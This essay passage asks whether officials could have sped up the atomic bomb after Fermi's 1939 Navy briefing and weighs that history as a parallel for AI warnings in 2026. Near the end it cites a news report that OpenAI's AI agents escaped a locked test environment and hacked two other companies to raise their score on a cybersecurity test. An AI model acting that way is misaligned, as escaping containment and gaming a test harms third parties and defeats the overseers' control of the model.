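Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941, and Roosevelt agreed to broaden the programme. Compton's committee did not deliver its third and last review until 6 November. The committee had not seen the MAUD report, so its favourable but more cautious verdict was a useful check, though Oliphant's talks meant it was not wholly independent. Bush reorganised the work just before the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

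Spending then rose, by Ord's figures, from $15 million over three years to $1.8 billion over the project's last three. Most of the $15 million must also have come after the decision, given how little the government had approved by November 1941. Bush could give Roosevelt estimates of the uranium needed, the size of the explosion and when a bomb could be ready, none of which Fermi had been able to give the Navy.

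### Would an earlier start have brought an earlier bomb?

The first bomb test came in July 1945, three years and seven months after the decision of December 1941. If the government had committed itself on the day of Fermi's briefing, the test would still have come well after October 1942, which is three years and seven months after the briefing. This is because for a good part of the 33 months between the briefing and the decision, the physicists lacked ideas and results that no official was withholding. Szilard had the idea of using graphite only in July 1939. The proof about uranium-235 and the Frisch-Peierls calculation both date from March 1940. Plutonium, a new element that offered a second route to a bomb without isotope separation, was not isolated until early 1941.

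The delays that officials caused are easier to count. If the Navy had paid for Szilard's experiments when he asked in the summer of 1939, Fermi could perhaps have measured the carbon that autumn, about six months sooner. Nearly five months passed between the advisers' recommendation of June 1940 and the Columbia contract, and almost three more between the MAUD report and Bush's meeting with Roosevelt. Together, these delays add up to about 14 of the 33 months. That is probably an upper limit, since removing one delay would often have left the physicists waiting for something else.

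Money might also have bought knowledge sooner. Frisch and Peierls needed no equipment for their calculation, and a few well-paid theorists might have done it in the summer of 1939. The British took sixteen months to turn the calculation into a report that persuaded ministers. On the same timetable, an American report would have been ready around the end of 1940, again a gain of about a year. Both estimates are uncertain by at least six months or so.

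Even this depends on a government being willing to act on such a report in peacetime. Ord estimates that the project employed a thousandth of the American population at its peak. Badash and colleagues found that in 1939 nuclear physicists themselves tended to think a weapon was so distant that the next generation would have to build it. In May 1941 Compton's committee knew far more than Fermi had in 1939, but it still expected a chain reaction to take up to 18 months and a bomb to take until 1945. Both estimates were right, the first to within a few weeks.

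The project also lost time after everyone had agreed on its importance. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Eugene Wigner’s Interview (1986)* (1995), Wigner blamed the Du Pont company, which had to learn nuclear physics as it went, for a delay of probably nine months in building the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. That delay is most of the time the Navy might have saved by heeding Fermi's briefing.

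If the bomb had been ready in the summer of 1944, while Germany was still fighting, it might have ended the war in Europe months sooner and saved a great many lives. It would probably also have destroyed a German city. An earlier start could also have helped the German project, because American physicists still published most of their fission work until the spring of 1940. When Szilard asked Fermi that spring to keep his measurement of carbon's neutron absorption secret, Fermi lost his temper and agreed only after Pegram persuaded him. If Fermi had made the measurement in the autumn of 1939, he might well have published it. The German physicist Walther Bothe got too high a figure for carbon in 1941, and the German project relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce.

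Teller argued similarly in *Memoirs* that the timing of fission's discovery kept Germany from getting the bomb first. Fission could easily have been discovered earlier. In the mid-1930s Fermi bombarded uranium in an apparatus that should have revealed it, but a thin sheet of aluminium foil stopped the fragments before they reached his detector.

The people who had pressed for action were divided about the result. Wigner, who insisted in 1939 on telling the government, later said the Germans had not been as close to a bomb as he and his colleagues feared. After Germany surrendered, he was among the physicists who wanted to demonstrate the bomb over uninhabited land before anyone used it on Japan.

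## Does the episode support the parallel with warnings about AI?

Writers on AI rarely cite the Navy meeting. Most cite either the conversation in Fermi's office about six weeks earlier, when he gave his figure of ten per cent, or the slow start of the Uranium Committee. The office conversation is a different kind of story because one physicist doubted another and no government was involved.

### Fermi's ten per cent

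Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI more capable than people, has discussed this conversation several times. In 2013 he argued against reading Rabi's reply about pneumonia as a lesson in multiplying tiny probabilities by huge harms. He wrote that ten per cent isn't tiny, and that Fermi should have given a higher figure because nothing then known counted against a chain reaction. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi had made the number up to seem soberly skeptical, and might have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply.

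Yudkowsky's claim about the neutrons is well supported, because the fragments of a split uranium nucleus have excess neutrons. His claim about the chain reaction is weaker, because nobody could have calculated in February 1939 whether enough of those neutrons would survive to sustain one. Even with graphite, the first pile, in December 1942, multiplied its neutrons by a factor only just above one. Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was probably too low, but a chain reaction in natural uranium was not certain either.

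In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky uses Fermi's ten per cent estimate to show that experts often fail to see a technology coming. He compares Fermi with Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later. Fermi, he writes, was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. That is a fair reading if Fermi's ten per cent covered both neutron emission and the chain reaction. But Fermi gave no date, and he had already begun looking for the neutrons when he made the estimate. Yudkowsky also says from memory that Fermi put fission power fifty years away a year later, but he didn't keep the citation.

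Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, retell the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they muddle the dates. They move directly from September 1933, when Szilard thought of the chain reaction while crossing a London street, to the "Nuts!" conversation, with Hitler as Germany's new chancellor. Hitler had been chancellor for six years by the time of that conversation.

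The dating mistake weakens their argument that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. In 1933 nobody knew of a nucleus that would release more neutrons than it absorbed, so a physicist would have had good reason to say "Nuts!" By 1939 Fermi had much less excuse. They also credit Fermi with changing his behaviour before he could see the technology himself, and reject the idea that every remote possibility deserves worry.

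### Waiting for scientists to agree

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, focuses more on the officials. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be running the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He expects it to act late and all at once, as it did over Covid in March 2020. His other precedent is the atomic bomb. He writes that the government lost time to an incompetent committee, but that once most scientists believed a bomb was close, it saw that it could not wait and launched the Manhattan Project.

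Aschenbrenner is right that the government was late, but agreement among scientists doesn't explain why it finally acted. Roosevelt expanded the work in October 1941 after hearing the British estimates, before Compton's committee had finished its last review. Aschenbrenner also says the Americans ignored a British report from March 1941, but the MAUD report dates from July. His date makes the American delay look several months longer than it was.

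There may never be a figure for AI as useful as the MAUD committee's 25 pounds. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes this point in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Nuclear inspectors can say roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium is enough to matter. Nobody can do the same for computing power, because an AI system's abilities also depend on its data, design and training. Panda adds that AI may have no "Hiroshima moment" that makes everyone realize at once what has arrived.

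Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that the signs would always be open to dispute, and that people hold back mainly for fear of looking foolish. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reacted, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Szilard had similarly said that most scientists' real fear was making fools of themselves, and that Einstein was valuable in 1939 because he had no such fear.

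Ord is the most careful of these writers about the comparison. He calls the bomb's history "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns against using it as a map. He finds it useful because all five major powers in the war attempted a bomb, so one can compare what stopped each of them. He also lists differences: AI is not itself a weapon, companies rather than governments may build it, and the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote in 2022.

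### From the bomb to AI

The argument behind the parallel is roughly that informed people saw early that fission would matter, officials discounted what they said, and the bomb came, so officials should now give more weight to informed people's warnings about advanced AI.

Some informed people saw early that a chain reaction might be possible. This wasn't difficult after the discovery of fission. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. But experts disagreed about what would follow. An official who decided in the spring of 1939 to trust them would have had to choose between Szilard, who was alarmed, and Bohr, who thought a bomb was out of reach. Szilard seems the obvious choice only in hindsight, since Bohr was more eminent.

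The earliest warnings also looked less convincing at the time than they do in hindsight. Szilard took out a secret patent on the chain reaction in 1934. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's investigation into whether Szilard's story holds lessons for AI. According to the report, the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian, attributes the military's lack of interest to how much was still unknown.

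Confident reassurance about uranium held up less well than cautious doubt. *Don't Worry*, by the researcher Anders Sandberg, describes an article in the May 1940 issue of *Scientific American* that assured readers uranium would not blow up New York. A French experiment had found that a chain reaction in uranium under water died out, and the article reported that most scientists thought this was very likely true in general. Two months earlier, Frisch and Peierls had calculated how small a bomb could be. Sandberg compares the article's reassurance to the claim that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself or do much harm. In his view, a failure under known conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result carries over smoothly to new ones. Engineers changed the conditions for uranium by slowing the neutrons and separating the isotopes.

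This is a good objection to complacency, but it doesn't show that a given warning is right. Officials also hear many proposals that come to nothing. According to one story about the October 1939 meeting, Colonel Adamson told the physicists that the Army had offered a prize to anyone who could kill a tethered goat with a death ray, and that nobody had claimed it. Historians remember Fermi's visit to the Navy because uranium worked. Nobody has counted the visits by distinguished people whose ideas failed, so an official can't learn from the episode how often such warnings come true.

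### What an inquiry is worth

The usual reply is that an official doesn't need to know whether a warning is true, because finding out is cheap. A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Suppose that spending a sum *c* has a probability *p* of leading to something worth *V*. On average the spending pays if

V > c/p

With an illustrative 10 per cent chance of success, spending the $1,500 that Gunn obtained would be worthwhile if success were worth more than $15,000. Spending the $1.8 billion that the government put into the project's last three years would be worthwhile only if success were worth more than $18 billion. With a 1 per cent chance, the thresholds are $150,000 and $180 billion, and the latter is about twice what the American economy produced in 1939.

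So false alarms are a much weaker objection to funding an inquiry than to funding a crash programme. Even if only one in a hundred proposals like Fermi's were sound, the Navy could have given all hundred $1,500 each for $150,000.

Even this undersells the inquiry, because its main use is to help decide whether to go on. Suppose it could show for certain whether a bomb would work. The government would then spend the large sum, *C*, only in the one case in ten where it did. The whole plan pays on average if

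p(V − C) > c, or V > C + c/p

With *C* at $1.8 billion and *c* at $1,500, success has to be worth only $15,000 more than the programme's cost, instead of ten times that cost. No $1,500 study could have given a certain answer, but even if *c* is $300,000, about what the government had approved for uranium by November 1941, the threshold rises only to $1.803 billion. A study that left some doubt would help less, but it wouldn't have to be very good to justify its price.

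By this standard Gunn's bureau behaved sensibly, though it could have spent more. The Navy's and Army's ordnance departments did not behave sensibly. They had no reason to start building a bomb in March 1939, but they should have paid someone to work out how large one would have to be.

The same reasoning carries over to AI fairly well. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists "building situational awareness" as one of its two main priorities for the US government, and suggests a congressional select committee on AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). A committee would cost very little compared with the industry it would study, and legislators could vote for one without being convinced of the danger.

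A cheap inquiry can still do harm. Fermi's measurement of carbon, for example, also brought a working pile closer and could have helped the Germans. Some AI research carries a similar risk, because a test that shows what a model can do may also show its makers how to improve it.

### Building and holding back

The physicists of 1939 wanted the government to help them develop fission before Germany did, whereas most people who warn about AI want governments to slow its development or oversee it. Fermi and Szilard needed public money, so official neglect delayed the bomb, but AI companies don't depend on public funding. The Federation of American Scientists put the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion, presumably in today's money, and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, most of it private. Companies can therefore develop the technology even if governments ignore the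 warnings. That is a good reason to listen to them, but it comes from the economics of AI rather than from Fermi's briefing.

It also matters that the alarm of 1939 was right about the technology but wrong about the particular danger. Fermi told the Navy that a bomb might be possible, and it was. Szilard and Wigner reasonably feared that Germany would build one first, but it never came close.

Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, draws a warning about AI from this episode. He argues that the scientists persuaded their government to enter a race that didn't exist, since Germany decided against a full-scale programme in 1942, and that they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. Belfield fears that people worried about AI will make the same mistake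 over China, and he advises them to check that a race exists before they join it. He accepts that the physicists were arguably right to act on what they knew.

Belfield relies heavily on Einstein's letter, but the evidence is against him there. MIRI concluded that the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The British work contributed much more, but Frisch and Peierls also feared a German bomb, so Belfield's point still holds if applied to them instead. His point is a problem for anyone who cites 1939 simply as a case for heeding warnings, because the government eventually heeded this one and built a weapon that many of the scientists came to regret.

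Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret is a closer match for today's calls for restraint, because he was asking laboratories to hold back and the plan would work only if all of them did. MIRI credits him with getting many sensitive results withheld, and says the effort largely ended when Joliot declined to suppress a paper on neutrons. Fermi was one of the people Szilard had to restrain in the spring of 1939, so it is odd that *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* likens the two men to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI who now both warn about it.

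Scientists had even less success in restraining the government once the bomb was nearly ready. *Linkpost: The Scientists, the Statesmen and the Bomb* reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on how Szilard and others failed to influence the use of the bomb on Japan or its spread after the war. The reviewer is not fully convinced by the report's stronger claim that only the people who make a decision can reliably affect it, but accepts that scientists who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with.

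### The warnings of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives. The signers believe that their companies are close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The text, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that this is a request for a way to slow down, not for a pause. According to the statement, the companies want help because each is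 under pressure not to slow down alone, which is the same difficulty Szilard had with Joliot.

These warnings are stronger than Fermi's because they are public, they make a specific request, and the people making them can point to things that have already gone wrong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, a week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Fermi could describe only a reaction that nobody had yet produced. But Fermi had nothing to sell. Executives who ask for rules on their own industry are more believable because they are giving up some freedom, but they may also expect the rules to burden smaller competitors more.

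Governments have stayed in contact. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he has talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI. Officials have also acted. The statement mentions work already under way to monitor the release of new frontier models, and Nolan writes that government restrictions had by then suspended some of Anthropic's models for weeks and delayed one of OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello.

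Three states had also passed laws on frontier AI safety by September 2026, when the lawmakers behind them published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and they called on the companies to work together to do so. Their appeal to the companies suggests that governments had not yet built the means of slowing development that the employees asked for in July. By then the AI warnings had led to much more official action than Fermi's briefing did in its first six months, but not to the international system for pacing AI that the signers wanted.
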